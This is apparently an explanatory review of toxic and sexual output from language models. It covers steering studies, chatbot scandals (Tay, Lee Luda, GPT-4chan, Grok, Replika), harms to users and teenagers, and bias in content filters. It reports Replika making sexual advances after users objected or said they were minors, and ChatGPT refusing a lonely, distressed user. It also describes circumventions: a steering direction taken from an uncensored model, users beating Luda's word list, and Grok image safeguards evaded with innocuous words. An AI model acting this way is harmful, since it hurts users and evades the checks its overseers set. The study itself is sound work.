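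The same problem appears when researchers give a model permission to be offensive. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), the prompt told simulated users that they were allowed to use toxic language. The researchers suggest that with permission alone, the model cannot adjust its language to the character's profile, its memories and the posts it has just read. Real users with mild tempers would react differently to the same permission than those with vicious tempers.

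AI agents on a social network reproduce some human patterns of toxicity more closely than others. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines Chirper, a social network whose users are all AI agents. As on human networks, most of the toxic posts came from many moderately toxic users rather than a few extreme ones. But toxic agents were less likely than toxic people to follow each other. On a measure where 0 means users follow each other without regard to toxicity, the agents scored 0.10 and people 0.20.

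These simulations show that the right prompt can produce a lot of abuse, which fits the idea that abuse is easy to elicit. They are much weaker evidence that models imitate abusive people well, because knowing whom to insult, when, and how harshly takes context, as irony does.

### What models show by default and what steering adds

It is hard to tell from prompting alone whether a model lacks a trait or just hasn't been asked to show it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to separate the two using persona vectors, feature directions for personality traits. They tested 53 traits in two post-trained models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they found the direction using much the same method as the Olmo 3 study, then added it while the model answered questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait.

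Each trait's label depended on its baseline B, the average score without steering, and on Δ, the average rise at the strongest setting.

- A trait was natural if B was at least 70 and Δ was at most 10.
- It was steerable if B was below 70 and Δ was at least 10.
- It was intractable if B was below 70 and steering hardly raised it, or if the researchers couldn't get usable examples of it.

Empathy was natural in both models, as were all nine traits concerned with getting tasks done. Patience, gentleness, respect and peacekeeping were also natural in both models on questions from schoolchildren. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged 7 of 17 traits desirable in a therapist. Six of those seven were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. We would expect this if post-training had taught the models a professional bedside manner.

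Steering had the largest effect on the following traits.

| Qwen3-8B | Rise | gpt-oss-20b | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 42.3 | Exaggeration | 45.5 |
| Impoliteness | 40.8 | Creativity or playfulness | 39.8 |
| Rigid use of protocols | 39.3 | Excessive validation | 35.0 |
| Making up facts | 38.6 | Sycophancy | 32.7 |
| Taking on the user's feelings | 36.6 | Confident interpretation | 29.7 |

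Impoliteness came second in Qwen3-8B, but it is the only openly rude trait among the ten entries. Excessive validation and sycophancy are ways of being nice, and playfulness is a good quality in a teacher. Most of these traits change the style of an answer in ways a judge can see at once. The results therefore fit the explanation based on how visible a trait is better than the one based on how nasty it is.

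The rises also can't show that rudeness is easier to bring out than empathy. A natural trait starts at 70 or more on a 100-point scale, so it can rise by at most 30 points, however well the steering works. If impoliteness rose from 5 to 46 and empathy from 80 to 90, impoliteness would gain about four times as many points but use 43% of its available room, compared with 50% for empathy. The models sounded empathetic without any steering, so in the ordinary sense of "easy", empathy is the easier trait to get from an assistant.

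Steering towards a natural trait could even weaken it. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards empathy lowered the empathy score by 8.4 points, and steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27.4. Zeng and colleagues list humour among that model's natural traits, but their test questions for it included a direct request for a joke, so a high baseline doesn't mean that the model is funny without being asked. Sarcasm was steerable in both models, but the definition included mockery that belittles the user, which is closer to abuse than to a dry remark.

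The scores warrant caution, partly because one of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, was also the judge and so graded its own answers. The team checked its grades against another judge's on three traits (evil, making up facts and sycophancy), none of them subtle. They also didn't try adding random directions of the same size, so part of the rise in exaggeration could come from disturbing the model in general. The ranking of traits may also depend on the training stage, as it did in Olmo 3.

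### Traits that resist

Evil was the trait that met the clearest resistance. When the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples that the researchers needed to find the direction. They instead extracted the direction from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to ignore moral limits. When they added it to the original model's activations, the average evil score of its answers reached as high as 61.6. The standard deviation was 44, so some answers scored very high and others near zero.

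In the answers that remained harmless, the model's written reasoning often began to move towards something harmful, flagged it, and then changed course. Post-training had made malicious answers hard to elicit but had not removed the model's ability to produce them, which is consistent with the toxic persona feature that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o. This method requires access to the model's internals and to a less restrained copy, so it is harder than typing a rude prompt.

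### Combining traits

Reproducing a personality means expressing several traits at once. Zeng and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen3-8B with two directions at a time, using all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, the model expressed both traits. In 67, one trait stayed strong while the other was largely lost. In the remaining 40, both scores fell by more than 20 points compared with steering for each trait alone.

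All 40 failures came from pairs in which both traits were steerable, and they made up a third of such pairs. No pair with a natural trait failed. Many of the failures involved anger, impoliteness or sarcasm. Steering towards evil and sarcasm together weakened both, so this method couldn't produce a cruelly witty character, although it could push the model towards either trait alone.

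## Toxic and sexual output in deployed chatbots

The public knows about toxic chatbots mainly from a few scandals, and only some of those involved a model reproducing its training text. South Korea's Lee Luda and the experimental GPT-4chan clearly reproduced theirs. Hostile users drove much of Tay's output, instructions about tone set off Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, and Replika's sexual advances came from an app that sold erotic conversation.

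### Tay and its hostile users

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it offline about 16 hours later. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American girl and posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist, sexist or antisemitic. Microsoft published few details of how Tay worked. Tay predates today's large language models, so it is weak evidence about how those models learn.

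Microsoft intended Tay to learn from its conversations. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) quotes the company's online promise that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". When Tay's tweets turned hateful, Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, then apologised and accepted responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

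Tay posted many of the offensive tweets because users told it to repeat after them. Those tweets aren't evidence of which traits Tay learned most readily, since it would have repeated compliments too. But others weren't repetitions, such as its answer when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened: "It was made up." Tay could have picked up that answer from users the same day or from its original training text, and Microsoft never made clear which.

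Tay's output wasn't all hateful. On its second day it tweeted "i love feminism now", although Microsoft's staff may have been editing its tweets by then.

Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China that may have been the basis for Tay, is the nearest thing to a control. By the time Tay launched, Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. This suggests that Tay's users mattered more than its basic design, but the two chatbots also differed in language, platform and local rules on public speech, so the comparison isn't proof.

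### Lee Luda and the private messages

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in 20 days, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). The company then suspended it over its remarks about minorities. For example, Luda told a user that it "really hates" lesbians and called them "creepy". Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* adds that it also expressed dislike when users asked about pregnant women.

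South Korea's privacy regulator investigated how Luda worked, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021) summarises the findings. Scatter Lab trained the system on about 9.4 billion private messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. About 600,000 people had uploaded these messages to the company's other apps, one of which estimated how much affection a couple felt for each other. Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties.

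If the regulator's description is right, a real woman had typed each of Luda's replies, so the chatbot was repeating human text verbatim rather than composing replies word by word as ChatGPT does.

Even so, a hateful reply from Luda doesn't prove that the original message was hateful. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) gives a longer version of the remark about lesbians: "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy." Somebody could have written that about cockroaches, and it became homophobic when the program selected it as an answer to a question about lesbians. A toxicity filter applied to the message alone might have rated it unpleasant but harmless.

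Scatter Lab had expected trouble and tried to prevent it with a list of banned words. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said in an interview for *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021) that the company had tested Luda on about 2,000 people for six months and drawn up the list from their conversations. Some 820,000 people then used the chatbot, and they found many ways around the list. Kim also pointed out that a sentence such as "I don't like that person" is discriminatory only in some contexts, which no list of words can detect.

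Kim rejected comparisons with Tay, saying that Luda did not immediately learn from its users' messages. The hateful remarks therefore probably came from the existing database and from the way the program matched replies to questions. Users contributed more to the sexual conversations. A week after the launch, posts on a male-dominated forum explained how to turn Luda into a "sex slave", and other users shared screenshots of their results.

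Luda could also seem warm. Before the scandal, users praised its natural tone and use of slang. After the shutdown, according to Kim, one user wrote to the company that Luda had remembered their birthday when even their parents hadn't. Kim had a commercial reason to repeat such letters, but they are evidence that the same messages supplied affection as well as abuse. Because a chatbot that picks its replies from a database can reuse a tender sentence as easily as a cruel one, Luda is a poor guide to whether a model that writes its own sentences reproduces tenderness less readily than cruelty.

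Scatter Lab rebuilt Luda to write new sentences, in large part because of privacy, and had three people check its training data for discrimination. The regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for its use of personal data. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court also awarded damages of up to 400,000 won per person in June 2025, and the ruling is now under appeal.

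### GPT-4chan and deliberate training on hate

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available model, to imitate 4chan's hateful "politically incorrect" board. Fortune (2022) reports that he used 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of the board, which also supplied the toxic text for the later experiment with Olmo-1B. Kilcher then let bots post the model's output on the board. The Gradient (2022) reports that they made over 30,000 posts in a few days. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports Kilcher's claim that the bots wrote more than a tenth of all posts on the board on one of those days.

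The model, GPT-4chan, produced hateful text in response to harmless prompts. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022) quotes a tester who prompted it with four tweets. One of the replies to the first tweet was a single racial slur, and the model continued the third, about climate change, with an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The training text is the obvious cause, and Kilcher, who called the project a "prank", never suggested another. The model came with a warning that it would very likely produce racism, sexism and other hate because of where its data came from.

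This agrees with the controlled experiments, but without a count of hateful posts on the board, it can't show that the model amplified the hate. It also doesn't show that a model can learn hate from little data. If the average post was 30 tokens long, Kilcher's collection held about 4 billion tokens, four times the smallest amount of 4chan text in the Olmo-1B experiment.

GPT-4chan may count against the claim that models miss subtler traits. In Kilcher's words, it captured the board's "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever". Nihilism and distrust are subtler traits in that they don't depend on any single word. Many of the board's users at first took the bots for people. They grew suspicious because the posts were so frequent and all seemed to come from the Seychelles, the false location Kilcher had given the bots.

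Kilcher was judging his own model, though, and admitted that the bots made "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves". Readers of an anonymous forum full of trolls may also tolerate a lot of incoherence.

Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, eventually disabled access to it, but people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times by then.

### Grok and the instruction to match the tone

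Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on July 8, 2025. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and that other users got it to write violent rape stories.

Some of the posts were less explicit. Maginative (2025) describes one in which a user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, and Grok gave the surname Steinberg and added, "Every damn time, as they say." Those words, otherwise an ordinary grumble, become an antisemitic insinuation after a Jewish surname, so they depend on context much as the burnt-roast joke does. Antisemites online also use the phrase as a fixed slogan, which makes it easier to learn than new irony.

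xAI published an unusually specific explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. On the night of July 7, a software update had added some old instructions to the text that Grok receives before each reply. The company then experimented with the instructions, removing some to see what changed, and blamed three of them:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
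- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its usual values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI's second instruction told Grok to match its surroundings and didn't mention Jews, Hitler or hatred. In a thread of gardeners discussing tomatoes, it would presumably have produced cheerful talk about tomatoes. Gopher similarly continued toxic openings with toxic text, though without being told to match them. The first instruction was more one-sided, since it encouraged offence but not kindness. Engadget also notes that some of the posts appeared without any prompting, which matching the tone can't easily explain.

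Musk and xAI gave explanations that are hard to reconcile. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On July 12, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with instructions, and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the text used in pretraining.

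Each explanation probably covers a different part of the cause. The instructions account for the timing, because the posts began after the update and xAI says the problem stopped when those lines were removed. But instructions can only bring out what a model is able to write, so Grok must have learned the slogan about surnames, and what it implies, from its training text or from posts it was shown. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the same instructions and threads to several models with different training text. If they all praised Hitler, the instructions would be the main cause, and if only Grok did, its training would be the likely one.

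xAI had also blamed Grok's instructions earlier that year. After Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, the company said an employee had changed the instructions without authorisation.

### Who starts toxic conversations

Logs of ordinary conversations are a useful check on these scandals because nobody chose them for being newsworthy. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) analyzes a public set of a million conversations, held between April and August 2023 on a free website where people could try various models. The models were mostly small, and had weaker safeguards than ChatGPT. About 295,000 conversations remained after the researchers removed non-English ones and prompts that appeared to be automated.

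They drew a random sample of 500 conversations in which OpenAI's automatic classifier had given at least one message a toxicity score of 0.25 or more. This classifier also counts sexual content, so "toxic" here includes erotic fiction that the user wanted. They read what came before the highest-scoring message in each conversation and sorted the conversations by what had led to that message.

- The other party demanded it, as when a user asked for a speech by Hitler about Jews.
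- The other party provoked it, as when a user told the model to play a pirate with permission to insult people.
- The conversation only hinted at it.
- It was an angry reaction to an earlier message.
- It came from nowhere.

Users were the main source of toxic content. They often wrote toxic messages themselves, asked for toxic replies, or set up scenes that invited them. Assistants rarely wrote anything toxic without encouragement. All the angry reactions came from users, usually because a model had refused a request or given a poor answer. One user swore at an assistant that had just supplied code.

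Two of the exceptions bear on the claim that models produce crude text more readily. In one, a user asked for a "non-erotic" dialogue that had to include an anatomical word, and the model wrote an erotic one. The anatomical word seems to have outweighed the instruction. In the other, a user asked for names for a company making newsreels about the Battle of Midway, then for funnier ones. The model offered "Sink the Japanese", which is hostile, although Schneider and colleagues allow that it might pass as black humour.

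The classifier made mistakes in both directions. The researchers disagreed with it in 8% of the conversations, including one where it had flagged the question "how can I remove these children?", which was about elements of a web page. It also gave a score of 0 to a request for a graphic sexual story about a 13-year-old. The team sampled only conversations that the classifier had flagged, so they could easily have missed messages like that one.

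The results also don't show whether toxic text is easier to elicit than other text, because users ask for some things far more often than others. If users asked for abuse 1,000 times and got it 600 times, and asked for dry humour 50 times and got it 40 times, the log would contain 15 times as much abuse, even though requests for humour succeeded more often (80% against 60%). A fair comparison needs the success rate for each kind of request, but the study counted only the toxic ones.

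Refusals also affect the logs. Toxicity was often highest at the start of a conversation, when users asked for what they wanted, and lower later, after many of the models had refused and the users had left.

### Replika and the market for sexual conversation

Replika, a companion app made by Luka, is an exception to the pattern of users starting such exchanges. Many users complained that the chatbot made sexual advances they hadn't invited. Jezebel reports that even the free version, which offers a "friend", sent people "spicy selfies" of a faceless figure in lingerie.

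The training text is one possible cause. Replika's website describes a collection of more than 100 million dialogues from across the web, and researchers who studied the complaints think the behaviour probably came from this data, according to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*. The company says it removes harmful material with automatic classifiers and users' help. In a safety post, Replika acknowledged that much depends on the training data and on what the model prioritises when it replies.

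Those priorities are a second possible cause, because Luka made money from sexual conversation. A $69.99 subscription unlocked a romantic partner, sexting and erotic role-play. Some users said their free chatbots "teased" them with hints of more intimate exchanges if they paid. An unwanted advance to a non-paying user therefore also advertised the subscription. The complaints can't show whether Luka intended these advances, trained the chatbot to make them by accident, or failed to stop them.

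According to The Decoder, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the shift towards romance began in about 2018. Luka, the company behind Replika, considered limiting it then, but kept it after users said that romantic conversations helped with loneliness. Users also collected advertisements in which Luka appeared to promise erotic chat, so the company partly created the demand itself.

Training on users' approval could spread such behaviour to people who don't want it. Replika tells users that they can "teach" the chatbot by voting down bad replies. According to an account from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the researchers reject this claim because users reported that the chatbot continued its advances after they had asked it to stop.

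A chatbot that learns from all its users' votes together could learn that flirting is popular even when most recipients don't want it. Suppose it sends 1,000 flirtatious messages, 200 to people who want them and 800 to people who don't. If 90% of the first group vote the message up, and only 10% of the second group vote it down because most just close the app, the system receives 180 votes in favour and 80 against.

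A type of reply can become common because it earns votes or subscriptions, even if it is rare in the training text. This would be amplification in the strict sense, but the reward would cause it, not any special ease of learning sexual text. A company that rewarded jokes or compliments in the same way could expect more of those.

In February 2023, after Italy's privacy regulator ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, the company filtered out erotic conversation for all users, including paying customers. Kuyda told Vice, in an interview quoted by PC Gamer, that with unfiltered models "it's just hard to make that experience safe for everyone". Many users were distraught at losing a partner. The speed of the change suggests that the sexual content of a finished product depends heavily on what its owner permits.

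Schneider and colleagues observed in 2024 that ChatGPT tended to refuse all erotic dialogue, including the harmless kind. They also found that an OpenAI model refused a message from someone who felt lonely, wanted to hurt themselves, and asked it to cheer them up or just chat. A filter strict enough to block most sexual and violent text can evidently block warm replies too, and a user who saw only that refusal would conclude that the model had no tact.

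xAI named the instruction to be engaging as one of the three causes of Grok's hateful posts, so trying to hold people's attention contributed to them as well. Such an instruction can have this effect even if most readers don't like hateful posts, as long as the people replying in a thread do.

### How incidents reach the public

News reports can't show that models are worse at irony than at insults, because newspapers don't cover chatbots that miss a joke. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, relies largely on such reports and doesn't include uneventful conversations, such as the millions people have had with Xiaoice. Its entry on Lee Luda, *Incident 106*, lists 13 reports, compared with 28 for Tay and five for a Russian chatbot that endorsed Stalin in 2017. These numbers measure how much attention each case received, not how often each chatbot misbehaved.

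Oh reports that Luda had 80 million conversations within days of its launch. Kim later counted about 20 controversial screenshots and maintained that 19 of them were "either manipulated or mosaics", in an answer mainly about leaked personal details. If only one conversation in a million had gone badly wrong, there would have been 80 bad ones, about four times the number of screenshots. The true rate could have been far higher, since most people who receive a nasty reply never publish it.

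A screenshot of a single reply can also hide its cause. It may leave out earlier messages in which the user coaxed the chatbot towards an insult, so the insult looks spontaneous. The opposite error is possible too, because a company facing criticism has an incentive to blame trolls, as Microsoft did, or a stray piece of code, as xAI did, and outsiders usually can't check.

The companies that run chatbots have the records needed to determine whether their chatbots produce toxic and sexual content more readily than subtler human traits. One of them could draw a few thousand conversations at random and have people read each in full and rate the chatbot's insults, sexual remarks, jokes and kindnesses. The raters would also note whether the user had asked for each, so that an unrequested joke would count as much as an unrequested insult.

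## Harms to users and communities

Toxic or sexual output can hurt people whether or not models produce it more readily than wit or tact. An unwanted sexual message from a chatbot can harm the person who receives it even if such messages are rare. Most of the evidence of harm comes from app reviews, product tests, lawsuits and regulators' investigations. These sources can show that particular people were harmed, and sometimes who was responsible, but they are a poor measure of how common the harm is.

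### Users of a companion chatbot

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied users' complaints about Replika's sexual advances. They collected 154,315 English reviews from the US Google Play Store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and used a classifier to keep the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 then picked out 1,040 that seemed to describe sexual harassment. Human annotators read those and rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800.

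The team defined harassment as unwelcome sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. This definition depends on the recipient's reaction, so it leaves out erotic conversations that users enjoyed. It includes complaints from people who had paid for a romantic partner and found the chatbot far more sexual than they wanted.

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
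|---|---|---|
| Persistent advances, often after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failure of the settings, votes or commands meant to stop it | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the relationship | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

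Some reviews fall into more than one row. One user had chosen the "brother" setting specifically to prevent flirting, and the chatbot flirted anyway.

Most Replika reviewers who described their feelings wrote of discomfort or disgust. A few reported panic attacks or sleepless nights. In 24 reviews, users had turned to the app for support, but its sexual behaviour got in the way. Another 20 reviews came from long-standing users who preferred earlier versions, and for them the harm was partly the loss of a warmer chatbot. One had talked to the app when nobody else was available to listen.

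Replika also frightened some users by claiming to watch them through their cameras. The researchers think the chatbot probably made this up, but some users concluded that a real person was typing the messages. The app also tried to reserve sexual subjects for paying customers, so one reviewer without a subscription couldn't discuss a personal difficulty that was somewhat sexual.

The 800 reviews are 2.3% of the negative reviews and about 0.5% of all reviews collected. Neither figure measures the share of users whom Replika harassed, because most users never write a review and unhappy ones may be more likely to. The method also lost some complaints. The annotators checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had selected, not the tens of thousands it passed over, and the length limit probably removed some of the most detailed accounts. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October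 2024, so the number of people affected could be far above 800.

The timing of the complaints suggests that Luka's product decisions were a major cause. Their share of monthly reviews peaked at 2.97% in December 2022, when Replika's male avatars began sending erotic selfies, as female avatars had since September. The press began covering the story just after the peak, so publicity is unlikely to have caused it. Complaints then fell sharply after Luka restricted erotic role-play.

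Namvarpour and colleagues compare users' reactions to those of people harassed online by other people, who can develop anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress. The comparison is reasonable for the immediate disgust and fear. Reviews can't establish whether the lasting effects are similar, because a review records one moment and has no comparison group. Researchers could find out by following a random sample of new users for several months and comparing those who received unwanted advances with those who didn't.

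### Children and teenagers

In 21 of the Replika reviews, the writers identified themselves as minors, and they tended to express disgust rather than fear. Other reviewers reported that the chatbot continued sexual role-play after they told it they were under age. Nobody can verify the age of an anonymous reviewer, and 21 is a small number, but stopping when a user claims to be a minor is a much simpler task than being tactful, and an adult product that continues has failed at it.

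A product test avoids the problem of self-selected complaints because the testers choose the prompts and can repeat them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the American children's charity Common Sense Media, describes one from October 2026. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on August 18, is a version of ChatGPT with its own settings, automatic classifiers and changes to the interface. Users get it if OpenAI knows or suspects that they are between 13 and 17. The testers ran a large set of prompts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts after the launch on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts.

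ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play held up. Several other protections didn't:

- Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversation about sensitive subjects.
- ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that called for it.
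- It still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it as a person, although OpenAI had written rules to discourage this.
- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it until it was safe.

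In 2026, a leading chatbot was better at withholding explicit sexual content from teenagers than at responding well to a teenager in distress. This may be partly because explicit content is easier to recognise, but that can't be the only reason. The testers were also explicit about suicide, and whether an alert was sent seems to have depended on the account's history.

The test can't measure how many teenagers have been harmed, because the testers wrote the prompts. The comparison of results before and after the launch is also imperfect, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the meantime. The institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it assesses, though it says these funders have no say over its results.

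Lawsuits describe individual children's experiences in much more detail. The best known concern Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and that November the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and those of several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the boy's death.

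### People in Grok's images

Some victims of sexual output never used a chatbot. Cases of X users getting Grok to undress real women in photographs came to light in May 2025, and by late December such requests had become a trend that also affected children. This harm comes from image editing on request rather than from text learned in pretraining. The user supplies the victim's photograph and chooses the sexual change, and an image model makes it. The model must have learned what bodies look like from its training images, but its training need not have included anything about the victim.

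The scandal is therefore weak evidence about language models. It shows that a few words were enough to get a sexual image of a real person from a widely used product. But a few words would presumably also have been enough for a harmless edit, such as adding a hat, so it doesn't show that sexual edits were easier to elicit.

The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026; PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses). Users had been able to ask the @Grok account to edit pictures since about April 2025. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The companies blamed "adversarial users", who got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Everyone who could see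 a public thread could see anything @Grok made in it, so the victim's friends or employer might find it.

Estimates of the number of images vary:

- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put it at about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children.
- News reports gave about 1.8 million since December 29, and a rate of more than 6,000 an hour.
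- AI Forensics, a research group, examined over 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December. More than half contained people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger.

The first estimate works out at about 11,000 an hour, nearly twice the rate in the news reports. The estimates may differ partly because each group counted different things as sexualised. The 2% figure covers everyone who looked young, whatever they were wearing, so it is not a rate of child abuse images. The commissioner took no position on the total but concluded that the images existed, which the companies didn't deny. X could count only what people had reported, which was 126 posts removed after complaints from Canada. xAI had no reliable way to count the images from its separate app and website.

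A survey is better than a regulator's finding for measuring how common a harm is, but a finding is much stronger evidence of who is responsible, because the regulator can question the company and test its defence. X and xAI argued that users, not the companies, decide what Grok makes. The commissioner rejected this in June 2026 because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made money from it. The commissioner found that they had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for a purpose that no reasonable person would consider appropriate.

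The Privacy Commissioner of Canada also found that xAI had rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk before launch. After starting an emergency response on December 28, the companies took more than ten days to introduce technical limits. X later reported that violations had fallen by about half, but never said how many there had been. The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could prove that their safeguards worked. The companies refused but added further restrictions, and the commissioner recorded the complaint as unresolved.

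The commissioner listed risks including damage to reputation, psychological distress, blackmail and job loss, and considered them serious enough to require express consent. The list does not show how many people had suffered these harms. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images that a Grok user had made from their pictures, and the British member of parliament Jess Asato sued in June.

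European regulators have been slower to reach a decision. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on January 12 and had made no finding by mid-October, when it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had also discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X then fixed this fault, which was unrelated to Grok.

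The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X had published three annual risk reports on its service without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also mentions an accusation that xAI trained Grok on such material. If a court upheld the accusation, training data would be part of the cause.

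The European Union has banned AI systems that undress people or generate child sexual abuse material. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's guide, the ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Michael McNamara, one of the ban's sponsors, described the people affected as "overwhelmingly women" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Vergnolle doubts that a new prohibition will achieve much if regulators don't enforce the rules they already have.

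### Communities and the cost of filtering

Lee Luda's remarks about lesbians and Grok's praise of Hitler concerned whole groups of people, most of whom had never spoken to either chatbot. Such harm is hard to document because it has no single victim who can complain to a regulator. The usual remedy, removing toxic text from the training data or steering a model away from it, can also harm the same groups.

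The harm comes from classifiers wrongly flagging harmless dialect and the names of minorities as toxic. Suppose that posts in a certain dialect make up 2% of a collection, and that a filter wrongly removes 20% of them but only 5% of everything else. The dialect's share drops to about 1.7%. Although this drop is small, the remaining posts represent the dialect badly because the filter removes those with the most distinctive slang and the slurs that speakers have reclaimed as friendly terms. Steering a finished model away from "toxic" words has a similar effect on what it writes.

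In 2021, Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 in several ways and tested it on tweets in African American English and in English more typical of white Americans. Detoxification made the model worse at handling both, but more so for African American English. It also made the model worse at continuing text that mentioned minority groups. The researchers traced the problem to toxicity datasets in which dialect and group names happen to occur alongside abuse, so the methods learned to avoid all three.

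GPT-2 is out of date, but developers still use similar filters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems on sentences from 102,727 English web documents in a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Four were filters for training text: a list of slurs, the list of sexual words that Google used for C4, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The other three were guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and replies during use: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from academic research.

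The researchers took the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged and compared how often each system flagged sentences about different people. The table leaves out the slur list and the two classifiers.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
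| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All four systems flagged sentences about transgender people roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. The slur list flagged 3.5% of sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people, because it contains few words associated with transgender people.

The comparison includes only sentences that had already set off a filter, so the rates don't mean that the word list removes half of everything written about men. Suppose the four filters together flag 100 of every 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the sexual word list flags 77 of the 100 in one group and 49 in the other. The comparison would show 77% against 49%, although both groups had lost the same amount of text. The first row therefore doesn't show that filters remove more writing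 about transgender people overall.

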